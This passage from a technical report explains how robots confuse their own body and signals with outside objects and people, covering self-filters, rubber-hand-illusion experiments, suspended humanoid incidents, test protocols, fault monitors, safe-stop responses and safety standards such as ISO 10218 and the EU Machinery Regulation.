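No margin in the table both tolerates a badly knocked camera and keeps a nearby hand in view. The teleoperation system later discards points with too few neighbours, because they are often noise, so a fingertip that sticks out of the margin might disappear too. NVIDIA acknowledges that cleaning up the depth image more aggressively may remove real obstacles.

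An arm that has stopped for an approaching hand could start again and hit it. The hand vanishes from the map once it comes within 2 centimetres, and if the software rebuilds the map from each new image, the path then looks clear. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm would cover the remaining 2 centimetres in 0.08 seconds. The industrial arm that Rustler and colleagues tested took 0.22 seconds to stop, so even an instant alarm would come too late to prevent contact.

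#### Filters that hide more, and filters that hide less

Some filters work on the two-dimensional image and delete every pixel where the robot should appear. *A real-time RGB-D perception pipeline for autonomous impact hammers in mining* (2026) describes one for a rock-breaking machine. This filter also hides any object between the camera and the hammer, however far the object is from the hammer. That may be acceptable at a mine where nothing should come between them, and the paper offers a three-dimensional filter for other settings.

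A more selective method compares two distances for each line of sight:

residual = expected distance to the robot − measured distance

If a hand rests on the arm, the sensor measures a distance about 3 centimetres shorter than expected. The 2024 proximity-sensing paper uses this kind of comparison to avoid discarding readings from obstacles that come between a sensor and the robot. The threshold for the difference must still be smaller than the thickness of a hand, which again requires good calibration.

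Software can also label points instead of deleting them. ROS's *robot_self_filter Documentation* describes a widely available filter that can mark each point as on the robot, outside it or in its shadow. A planner could then treat the space behind the arm as unknown rather than empty, but a person's hand inside the margin around the robot would still be labeled as part of the robot.

All these filters also depend on the body model. When the humanoid G1 learned its shape from too many wrong outlines, its model included false body volume around the other agent. A self-filter that used such a model would delete part of a person from the sensor data, even if the camera were perfectly calibrated.

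### Robots that misjudge where their own hands are

An outside object may also distort a robot's sense of its body, as a fake hand does to people in the rubber hand illusion. Hinz, Lanillos and colleagues (2018), in *Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection*, reproduced the illusion on a robot arm with artificial skin. The software searched for the posture that best fitted the joint readings, the camera image and the timing of touches. When the researchers covered the real arm and touched it while the camera recorded matching touches on a fake one, the robot's estimate of its hand's position drifted towards the fake hand.

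A weighted average shows the basic effect:

drift = distance to the fake hand × visual weight ÷ (visual weight + joint weight)

If the fake hand is 15 centimetres away and the joint readings have ten times the weight of the image, the drift is 15 ÷ 11, or about 1.4 centimetres. In the full model, the fake hand also has less influence the farther away it is.

Hinz and colleagues compared the robot with 20 people. When the rubber hand was 15 to 25 centimetres away, the position where people felt their own hand to be shifted by 1.3 to 1.5 centimetres on average. At 30 centimetres or more, the shift was not clearly different from zero. The robot's drift also faded with distance, but this is weak evidence that people and the robot work the same way, because the researchers had tuned that part of the model to the human data. They had also added noise to the robot's joint readings, whereas a factory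 arm that relies only on accurate joint sensors would not drift.

Zhao, Lu and Zeng (2023), in *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion*, measured how such an error affects pointing. They hid an iCub humanoid's hand behind a tablet that showed live video of the hand, rotated by a chosen angle. The robot then pointed at a target.

| Rotation of the hand on the screen | Pointing error |
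|---|---|
| 12° | 12° |
| 30° | 24° |
| 45° | 0° |

The robot fully accepted the small mismatch and ignored the largest one. If its hand were 12 centimetres long, an error of 24 degrees would put the fingertip 5 centimetres from the target. So for a robot that combines its senses in this way, a slightly shifted camera may be more dangerous than a badly shifted one. In simulation, less accurate joint sensing made the robot accept larger mismatches. Both robots worked in arranged scenes, and neither study reports any harm.

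Inertial sensors can also give a robot false readings of its own motion. Many detect motion through a tiny suspended mass, and laboratory experiments have shown that outside sound or vibration can shake this mass. The robot then registers a movement it never made. If the false reading indicates a tilt, a drone or walking robot that corrects for it will tilt itself in the opposite direction.

### Robots that damage themselves

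#### Hitting its own body

Robots with several limbs can hit themselves, so planners check each proposed movement for self-collision. Checking every pair of parts takes time, so the motion planner *cuRoboV2* (2026) skips pairs that are neighbours, that already overlap in a resting posture, or that never touch in a large sample of postures.

A sample can miss a rare collision. If two parts touch in one posture out of 100,000 and the software tests 100,000 independent random postures, the chance of missing the collision is:

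(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 37%

With a million postures, the chance falls to about 0.005%. *cuRoboV2* spreads its samples more evenly than random sampling would, so these figures are only a guide. A more lasting problem is that the list of skipped pairs applies only to the body in the model. A longer gripper may hit a part the old one could never reach.

Damage can lead a robot to hit itself without either the planner or the camera detecting the danger. If a forearm has bent by 8.7 degrees near the elbow and the hand is 0.6 metres beyond the bend, the hand is about 9 centimetres from its modelled position. A self-filter with a 5-centimetre margin leaves the hand in the map as a false obstacle, which at least shows that something is wrong. If the margin is 10 centimetres, the filter deletes the hand, and the robot could drive it into its own hip while the map shows free space.

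#### Forcing a jammed joint

Many controllers keep adding torque while a joint lags behind its target. A robot may therefore push harder if it mistakes a jammed joint for an outside load, or a person leaning on its arm for stiffness in its own joints.

In a typical electric motor, torque is roughly proportional to current, and heat in the windings rises with the square of the current. If a joint is stuck and the controller raises the torque from 12 to 36 newton-metres, the motor produces about nine times as much heat. The motor may burn out, or the gears may break first. A limit on torque, or on how long the motor can push without moving, would prevent most of this damage, whatever the cause.

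#### Balancing without the ground

In 2025, two videos of suspended Unitree H1 humanoids thrashing their arms and legs spread widely. The H1 is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms. Only one of the incidents has a documented cause.

The first incident happened in a Chinese factory. *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the robot knocked over equipment until a man regained control by adjusting its support. heise online's *Malfunction* reports instead that engineers switched the robot off, and adds that nobody was hurt. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggests that the tether may have made the robot register a loss of balance. The incident is therefore not good evidence of any particular error.

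VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* reports that the robot's operator, Cix Liv, said the second incident happened because Liv's team had run a whole-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Dynamic Business reports that the robot threw boxes across the room and brought down the crane that was holding it up. Liv asked people to share the video to help pay for repairs. The explanation is credible because Liv operated the robot and blamed Liv's own team, but without published sensor logs it is only probable.

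A balance policy normally corrects a tilt by pushing a foot against the ground. When the robot hangs in the air, the same command only swings the leg, and the trunk turns or sways in response. If the policy treats this new movement as another disturbance, it corrects again:

next tilt = current tilt × gain

As an illustration, a 2-degree tilt shrinks to 0.06 degrees after ten corrections with a gain of 0.7, but grows to 28 degrees with a gain of 1.3. A difference like this can make a controller that works well on the floor move the robot violently in the air. The robot responds to the effects of its own corrections as if they were an outside disturbance, which is an own-as-outside error. Checking for weight on the feet before starting the policy would probably have prevented this.

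### Other causes and existing protections

Many robot accidents have nothing to do with how a robot sorts its sensor signals. For example, a worker may reach into a machine to clear a blockage just as a colleague restarts it, and the robot then hits the worker while carrying out its program correctly. An accident record that shows only that a robot struck someone is therefore not evidence of a self-other error. Such an error could also go unnoticed if the report leaves out the sensor data.

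The strongest case, Mars Polar Lander, involved conventional software with a missing line, not a learned self-model. JPL's board also described heavy pressure on the project's budget and schedule. The loss is good evidence that self-caused signals can destroy a machine, but it is little help in judging whether learning robots are more dangerous than programmed ones.

Simple protections can also prevent much of the harm. A factory arm that is bolted down and always carries the same tool can use a fixed body model, which leaves few opportunities for mistakes. Limits on speed and force reduce injuries even if the robot cannot identify what it has touched. If engineers did switch off the robot in the Chinese factory, they could do so without knowing why it was thrashing.

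These protections have limits. A fixed model becomes wrong if the camera is knocked out of position, and if the model omits a heavy tool the robot is carrying, impacts will be harder than predicted. An emergency stop works only if someone is close enough to use it in time. Mars Polar Lander would have hit the ground a little over two seconds after its engines stopped, while a radio signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive. Even a prompt stop can cause harm if the robot is walking freely, because a 47-kilogram humanoid that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button.

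## Detecting the errors before and during use

Limits on speed and force make a robot's mistakes less harmful, but they don't show which mistakes it makes. Whoever approves a robot for a workplace or home can provoke these mistakes before the robot goes into use and monitor for them afterwards.

### List what each judgement depends on

The tester first lists every signal that the robot uses to move or to detect contact, and marks whether wiring or inference ties it to the body. For each inference, the tester also notes what it relies on:

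| What the robot infers | What it relies on | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These pixels show its arm | Joint angles, body shape, camera position | A knocked camera, a bent link |
| This torque comes from its own weight and movement | Joint angles, weight of arm and tool, friction | An unregistered tool, a worn gear |
| This touch came from its other hand | Joint angles, skin on both hands | A bare metal finger, a trapped hand |
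| This moving shape follows its commands | A shared clock, the usual delay | A slower network, a mimic |

Joint angles appear in three of the four rows, so one faulty encoder could spoil three judgements at once.

The list should also show which signals the software uses. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of how VLAs perform on altered hardware, added errors of 5 centimetres and 8 degrees to the hand's position readings. The first movement of the model π0.5 changed no more than it does by chance. X-VLA, which commands absolute hand positions and so depends on the readings, succeeded about 20 percentage points less often. LingBot-VA did not read the robot's posture. A robot that ignores a signal will pass any test that corrupts only that signal, but passing doesn't show that it can detect the fault.

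### Count the two errors separately

A single accuracy figure can hide a dangerous robot. Suppose a test includes 1,000 contacts, of which the robot made 950 itself and people made 50. A robot that labels every contact as its own is right 95% of the time and misses every person. The tester should therefore calculate two rates:

own-as-outside rate = own signals labelled as outside ÷ all own signals

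outside-as-own rate = outside signals labelled as own ÷ all outside signals

The robot in the example scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second. "Unsure" answers need to be counted separately, because a robot could otherwise avoid both errors by always answering "unsure".

Research on failure detection offers some useful rules for counting correct and false alarms. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports separately the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. It also measures how early the alarms come, but warns that a detector can look fast without being useful, for instance if it raises an alarm at the start of every run. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), an alarm counts as a detection only if the score is above the alarm threshold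 after the failure has begun, while any alarm during a successful run counts as false.

The number of trials limits how low an error rate a test can establish. If a robot makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 error-free trials. For each task on a real robot, the surgical study used 20 successful runs and 10 failed runs of each kind. Even with no errors on these runs, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% and the miss rate as high as 26%.

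### Six tests

The tests below recreate situations that have misled robots in experiments or could easily do so.

| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike: an identical robot stands nearby, first in a different pose and then in the same one. The tested robot then leaves the picture. | The robot finds itself when the poses differ, reports "unsure" when they match, and reports "not visible" when only the lookalike remains. | It takes the lookalike's body for its own. |
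| Delayed mimic: a screen shows the robot's movements late, with a delay that shrinks from one second to a few hundredths. | It rejects every delay longer than its stated timing resolution, and still recognises its own arm afterwards. | It accepts the late copy, or begins to reject its own arm. |
| Touch: a padded force gauge, and later a person, presses on the robot while it rests, moves and touches itself. | It reports every press above its stated minimum force, and reports no outside contact when it only moves or touches itself. | It misses the press, pushes back harder, or labels the press as self-touch. |
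| New tool: the tester attaches a tool of known weight and length without telling the software, then removes it. | It reports an unexplained change both times and restricts its movement until it has the right measurements. | It treats the tool's weight as a push, or swings the tool through space that the tool does not fit. |
| Shifted camera: the tester turns the camera by 1 degree, then by 3. | It reports that its arm appears in the wrong place and stops relying on the camera near people. | It maps its arm as an obstacle, deletes a nearby hand, or learns a deformed body. |
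| Failed encoder: the tester freezes one joint reading, then shifts it by 5 degrees. | It reports a fault, ideally in the right joint, and switches to a safe fallback. | It blames an outside contact, or keeps adding torque. |

The lookalike test includes a scene without the tested robot because some methods, such as the one for the G1 humanoid, always pick one of the bodies in view. The touch test should begin with the gauge and involve a person only after the measured forces have proved safe.

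Each test also needs a comparison run in which nothing relevant changes. In LIBERO-RIG, 30 of 2,000 episodes with the model NORA ended differently after the researchers moved the wrist camera, which NORA does not use. Differences of that size can therefore arise by chance.

A camera test alone may be too narrow. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested three VLAs under seven kinds of change. Changes to the camera and to the robot's starting posture hurt performance the most. Testers should therefore vary the starting posture and shift the robot's base, as well as moving the camera.

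Faults created in software are convenient for testing but may differ from real ones. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which presents a toolkit for adding such faults to recordings, warns that its results measure a system's sensitivity to faults, not its safety. A tester who freezes an encoder reading in software should also test with the encoder unplugged and the arm's torque limited. The tests need repeating after any change to the robot's body, tools or software.

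### How many false alarms a monitor gives

Once the robot is in use, it can raise an alarm whenever a residual is too large. The momentum observer detects contact this way, and the same approach works for camera images or wheel speeds.

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still be a nuisance. If a monitor checks ten times a second and gives one false alarm per 10,000 checks, the result is:

10 checks × 3,600 seconds ÷ 10,000 = 3.6 false alarms an hour

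The monitor would raise about 29 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. If real errors happen once every 100 hours and the monitor catches 90% of them, only about one alarm in 400 is real. People who work with the robot would probably start to ignore the alarms.

Waiting for three high readings in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if the checks were independent, because an error in the model usually lasts for several checks while the arm stays in the posture that caused it. With independent checks, three false readings in a row would occur once in a trillion checks, or about once in 3,000 years at ten checks a second. The contact detector CoPRE waits for three high readings, yet on one arm its false alarms still took up about two minutes in every hour of new free movement. Waiting also delays a real alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which an arm moving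 at 0.25 metres per second travels 5 centimetres.

#### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Many recent detectors choose their threshold by conformal prediction, which needs no examples of failure. The surgical study used it in three steps:

1. The robot completes 19 successful runs.
2. The software notes the highest error score in each run.
3. It sets the threshold at the highest of these 19 scores.

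If the next successful run is under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs, including the new one, is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the new run has a 1 in 20 chance of setting off a false alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) likewise limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole run rather than at each check.

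At a rate of 5% per run, a robot that repeats a 30-second task would give six false alarms an hour, more than the monitor in the first example. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the tester might have recorded. About one set in seven would produce a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 10%.

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) varies the threshold during a task and describes its error level as approximate. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which studies two-armed robots, warns that the guarantee does not strictly hold once hardware wears, sensors drift or surroundings change. The guarantee would also stop holding if the robot were given a new tool.

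#### Drift that the monitor absorbs

A monitor that adapts can miss a change that happens slowly enough. Suppose a torque sensor warms up and its reading drifts by 0.01 newton-metres a second, while the software absorbs 1% of any unexplained torque each second. The residual then levels off at:

0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1 newton-metre

An alarm set at 5 newton-metres never goes off, even though the reading is off by 6 newton-metres after ten minutes. The software can detect this error by keeping the original model unchanged and raising a second alarm when the total correction passes a fixed limit.

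### What recent detectors catch

*Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) tested a network that detects faults in cameras and other sensors. It detected 83.9% of sensor failures and 86.0% of camera failures, with false alarms in about 0.1% of fault-free cases. CoPRE, by Zhu and colleagues, detected a slightly smaller share of light contacts and gave false alarms more often.

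The paper on sensor faults describes its network as giving virtually no false alarms. But at ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about 36 false alarms an hour if each check counted as a separate case. The network rarely confused a camera fault with a sensor fault. Nearly all of its errors were faults it classified as normal operation, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that every sensor works.

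Detection rates also depend on the size of the fault. On the G1, CoPRE detected 56% of pushes against the lightest stack of books, which took about 1.5 newtons to move, and all pushes against the heaviest, which took 5.5 newtons. A tester should therefore ask for the smallest force or error that the monitor catches reliably, as well as the average detection rate.

### Letting sensors check each other

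A second, independent sensor can help show what caused a residual. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* matches checks to types of fault: comparisons between different sensors for calibration errors, such as a shifted camera, and separate health checks on each sensor for broken hardware and bad weather. Software faults often leave frames missing, old or empty, so the system should check timestamps and frame order.

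Adding sensors does not always reduce errors. *PREVENT* (2025) describes a mobile laboratory robot that looked for hazards such as a chemical spill under a sheet of paper. Over 54 runs, single sensors mostly missed hazards. Pairs did better but sometimes stopped the robot when it was safe to continue. A larger combination avoided both problems, but the researchers chose it using these same runs, so it still needs testing in new situations.

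Software can also look for signs of conflict between sensors in a system that already combines them. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (2026) does this for drones that estimate their motion from an inertial sensor and other sources. When the sources conflict, the estimated speed changes rapidly, and the method detects these changes without using information about how the estimator works. It would probably miss a smooth error shared by all the sources.

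#### Faults that sensors share

Sensors are rarely fully independent. Two cameras on the same bracket move out of place together, and two calculations that use the same wrong arm length can agree perfectly. If each of two sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a shift, and the failures are independent, both fail in one shift in a million. If 5% of failures affect both sensors, for instance because the sensors share a power cable, both fail in about one shift in 20,000, or about 50 times as often.

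### Comparing where the arm is with where it appears

The robot can use its joint angles to calculate where its arm should appear in the camera image, then measure how far the arm appears from that position. Checking several points helps to find the cause of the error. In the table, the camera is 1.5 metres from both the arm and a mark on the wall, and the hand is 0.6 metres from the elbow. The figures show roughly how far each point appears from its expected place.

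| Cause | Elbow | Hand | Mark on the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera turned by 1° | 26 mm | 26 mm | 26 mm |
| Robot's base moved sideways by 26 mm | 26 mm | 26 mm | 0 |
| Elbow encoder wrong by 2.5° | 0 | 26 mm | 0 |
| Forearm bent by 2.5° at the elbow | 0 | 26 mm | 0 |

A robot that looked only at its hand could not tell a forearm fault, a turned camera and a shifted base apart. Looking at the elbow as well separates forearm faults from the other two, and looking at the wall mark separates a turned camera from a shifted base. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* makes the related point that several methods can work out the camera's position relative to the robot from one picture of the arm, but that this alone is not enough to correct the robot's movements.

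The last two rows remain identical, so the robot would need another measurement, such as the torque at the elbow in a different posture, to tell a bent forearm from a faulty encoder. The check also fails when something hides the arm, and it cannot detect errors smaller than the camera's own measurement error.

### Small random movements as a check

If the robot is unsure whether something in view is part of its body, it can make a small movement and watch whether the thing follows. Each time, it moves a few millimetres in a random direction: left, right, up or down. It also varies the pause before each movement so that nobody can anticipate it.

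An unrelated object might match each probe with a probability of one in four. If the probes are independent, the chance that it matches ten in a row is:

(1/4)¹⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,048,576

The chance of falsely matching an unrelated object is about one in a million, but a robot that tests 20 such objects every minute would make a false match about once every 36 days.

Requiring ten perfect matches also makes the robot reject its own hand too often. If the camera correctly registers the hand's movement 95% of the time, the hand matches all ten probes in only 60% of tests. Allowing a few misses works better if the robot makes more probes:

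| Rule | Robot's own hand rejected | Unrelated object accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 matches out of 10 | 40% | 1 in 1 million |
| At least 8 out of 10 | 1.2% | 1 in 2,400 |
| At least 16 out of 20 | 0.3% | 1 in 2.6 million |

These figures do not apply to an object that moves because the robot moves, such as its shadow or a cup in its gripper, or to a second robot that receives the same commands and responds too quickly for the camera to detect a lag. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second cannot reliably detect a lag of less than about 33 milliseconds. Random probes therefore rule out coincidence, but the robot needs other evidence, such as touch or position, to rule out something that quickly copies its movements.

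Probing can also be dangerous. If the robot moves 5 millimetres further into a hand trapped against a table, without yielding, the stiffness that Rustler and colleagues assumed for a hand gives an increase in force of:

75,000 × 0.005 = 375 newtons

A movement of 2 millimetres would already press on a trapped hand with more than the limit of 140 newtons. A robot should therefore not probe while touching something it can't identify, and should limit its torque during every probe. Probing could also tip over a robot that is struggling to balance.

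### What the robot should do when it is unsure

An alarm can trigger a milder response than an emergency stop. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has two thresholds for its residuals, and passing the lower one puts the car into a degraded mode. Large residuals from both satellite positioning and LiDAR (laser distance sensing) trigger an emergency stop, but a large residual from satellite positioning alone does not. One other group of sensors can trigger the stop by itself.

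Slowing down and then stopping is usually a sensible response for an arm bolted to the floor. But Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-layered Safety of Redundant Robot Manipulators via Task-oriented Planning and Control* that locking the joints can cause further collisions if whatever touched the arm is still moving. Their arm has more joints than its task needs, so the part that was touched can yield while the hand continues the task. If a faulty sensor triggered the alarm, though, the arm would yield to a push that did not exist.

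A robot can also back away when it detects a collision. In a demonstration by Zhu and colleagues, an arm that was putting down a block bumped into a cup, retreated and put the block elsewhere. With a different detector, the arm kept going and knocked the cup over. The safest way to retreat is back along the path the arm has just taken, because that space was recently free.

#### Robots that fall when they stop

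If a humanoid as tall as the Unitree H1 lost power and toppled like a rigid rod, the top of its head would hit the ground at:

√(3 × 9.81 × 1.8) ≈ 7.3 metres per second

A real robot's joints would fold and change this speed, but a fall could still injure someone. A reasonable order of responses for a balancing robot is:

1. Keep the balance controller running, stop the arms and limit their force.
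2. If a hand or arm may be trapping someone, release the pressure.
3. Move away from people if the legs and sensors still seem reliable.
4. Crouch or sit down slowly.
5. Cut the power once the robot can no longer fall.

If a robot needs the doubtful signal for balance, it has to rely on its other sensors. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk and recover from pushes using only its joint encoders. The humanoid was less robust than with its inertial sensor, but this kind of control could be enough to let a robot sit down after that sensor fails. The robot has to learn it beforehand because there is no time to learn during a fall.

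Legged robots can also switch to another way of walking. Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026), in *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, used proprioception to detect a damaged leg so that a four-legged robot could choose a suitable three-legged gait. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes a controller trained to keep a 68-kilogram four-legged robot walking after one joint suddenly lost power.

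In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026), a network identifies the fault from recent sensor readings, and the robot switches to a controller trained for that fault. The network can choose only from a fixed list of faults. If a person holds the robot's leg, the network might mistake this for a broken motor and switch the robot to the wrong controller, which would be an outside-as-own error. Tests should therefore include pushes and snagged legs as well as real faults.

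### What standards and law ask for

#### Industrial arms

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers robots in workplaces that exclude the public. It has clauses on fault detection, stopping, and speed and force limits, and a method for measuring stopping time. It also has clauses on setting the payload and the tool centre point (the reference point on the tool). These settings matter because a robot can misread the weight of an unregistered tool as an outside push. No clause heading mentions distinguishing the robot's body from its surroundings.

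The new robot safety standard requires more than twenty safety functions, compared with a few in the 2011 version, according to *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* by the robot maker Universal Robots. The machine-safety firm IBF Solutions says the standard also largely drops the single reliability level for all safety functions. Designers now use a default level for each function or carry out a detailed risk assessment. A tester should check which functions depend on the robot's self-model, because an error in the model could disable several of them.

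#### Balancing robots

BSI, Britain's standards body, says existing standards did not address industrial robots that have to balance actively. ISO is developing one that does, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), which had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. It covers robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels, but excludes household robots and robots that a person steers continuously.

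A study group at the engineering association IEEE has asked for measures of stability, test methods and standards for how robots respond to a fall, according to The Robot Report. Prather notes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that the group's report is a roadmap rather than a standard. In August 2026, China proposed writing at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including methods for testing them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

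#### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply to new machines sold there. Several of its requirements bear on self-other errors:

- Users must be able to test the safety functions, where this is applicable.
- A fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
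- Manufacturers must prevent a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard.

The last requirement appears to cover a robot that includes a person's weight in its self-model and then moves dangerously when the person steps away. For software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines, the regulation also requires records of safety-related decisions to be kept for a year. These records could help investigators find self-other errors that ordinary accident reports leave out.

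The regulation generally requires machines to have an emergency stop, except where one would not reduce the risk. The stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid that sits down before cutting its power seems to fit these requirements better than one that goes limp.

Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour face the stricter of two groups of assessment procedures. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the main requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, through further legislation that must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect of this change will depend on what that legislation contains.

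The 2026 regulation also explains that an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only to improve performance or convenience. A filter that removes the robot's arm from the camera image could also remove a person's hand, yet it might not meet this definition if its maker offers it only as a planning aid. The tester should check the filter's stated purpose and run the shifted-camera test either way.
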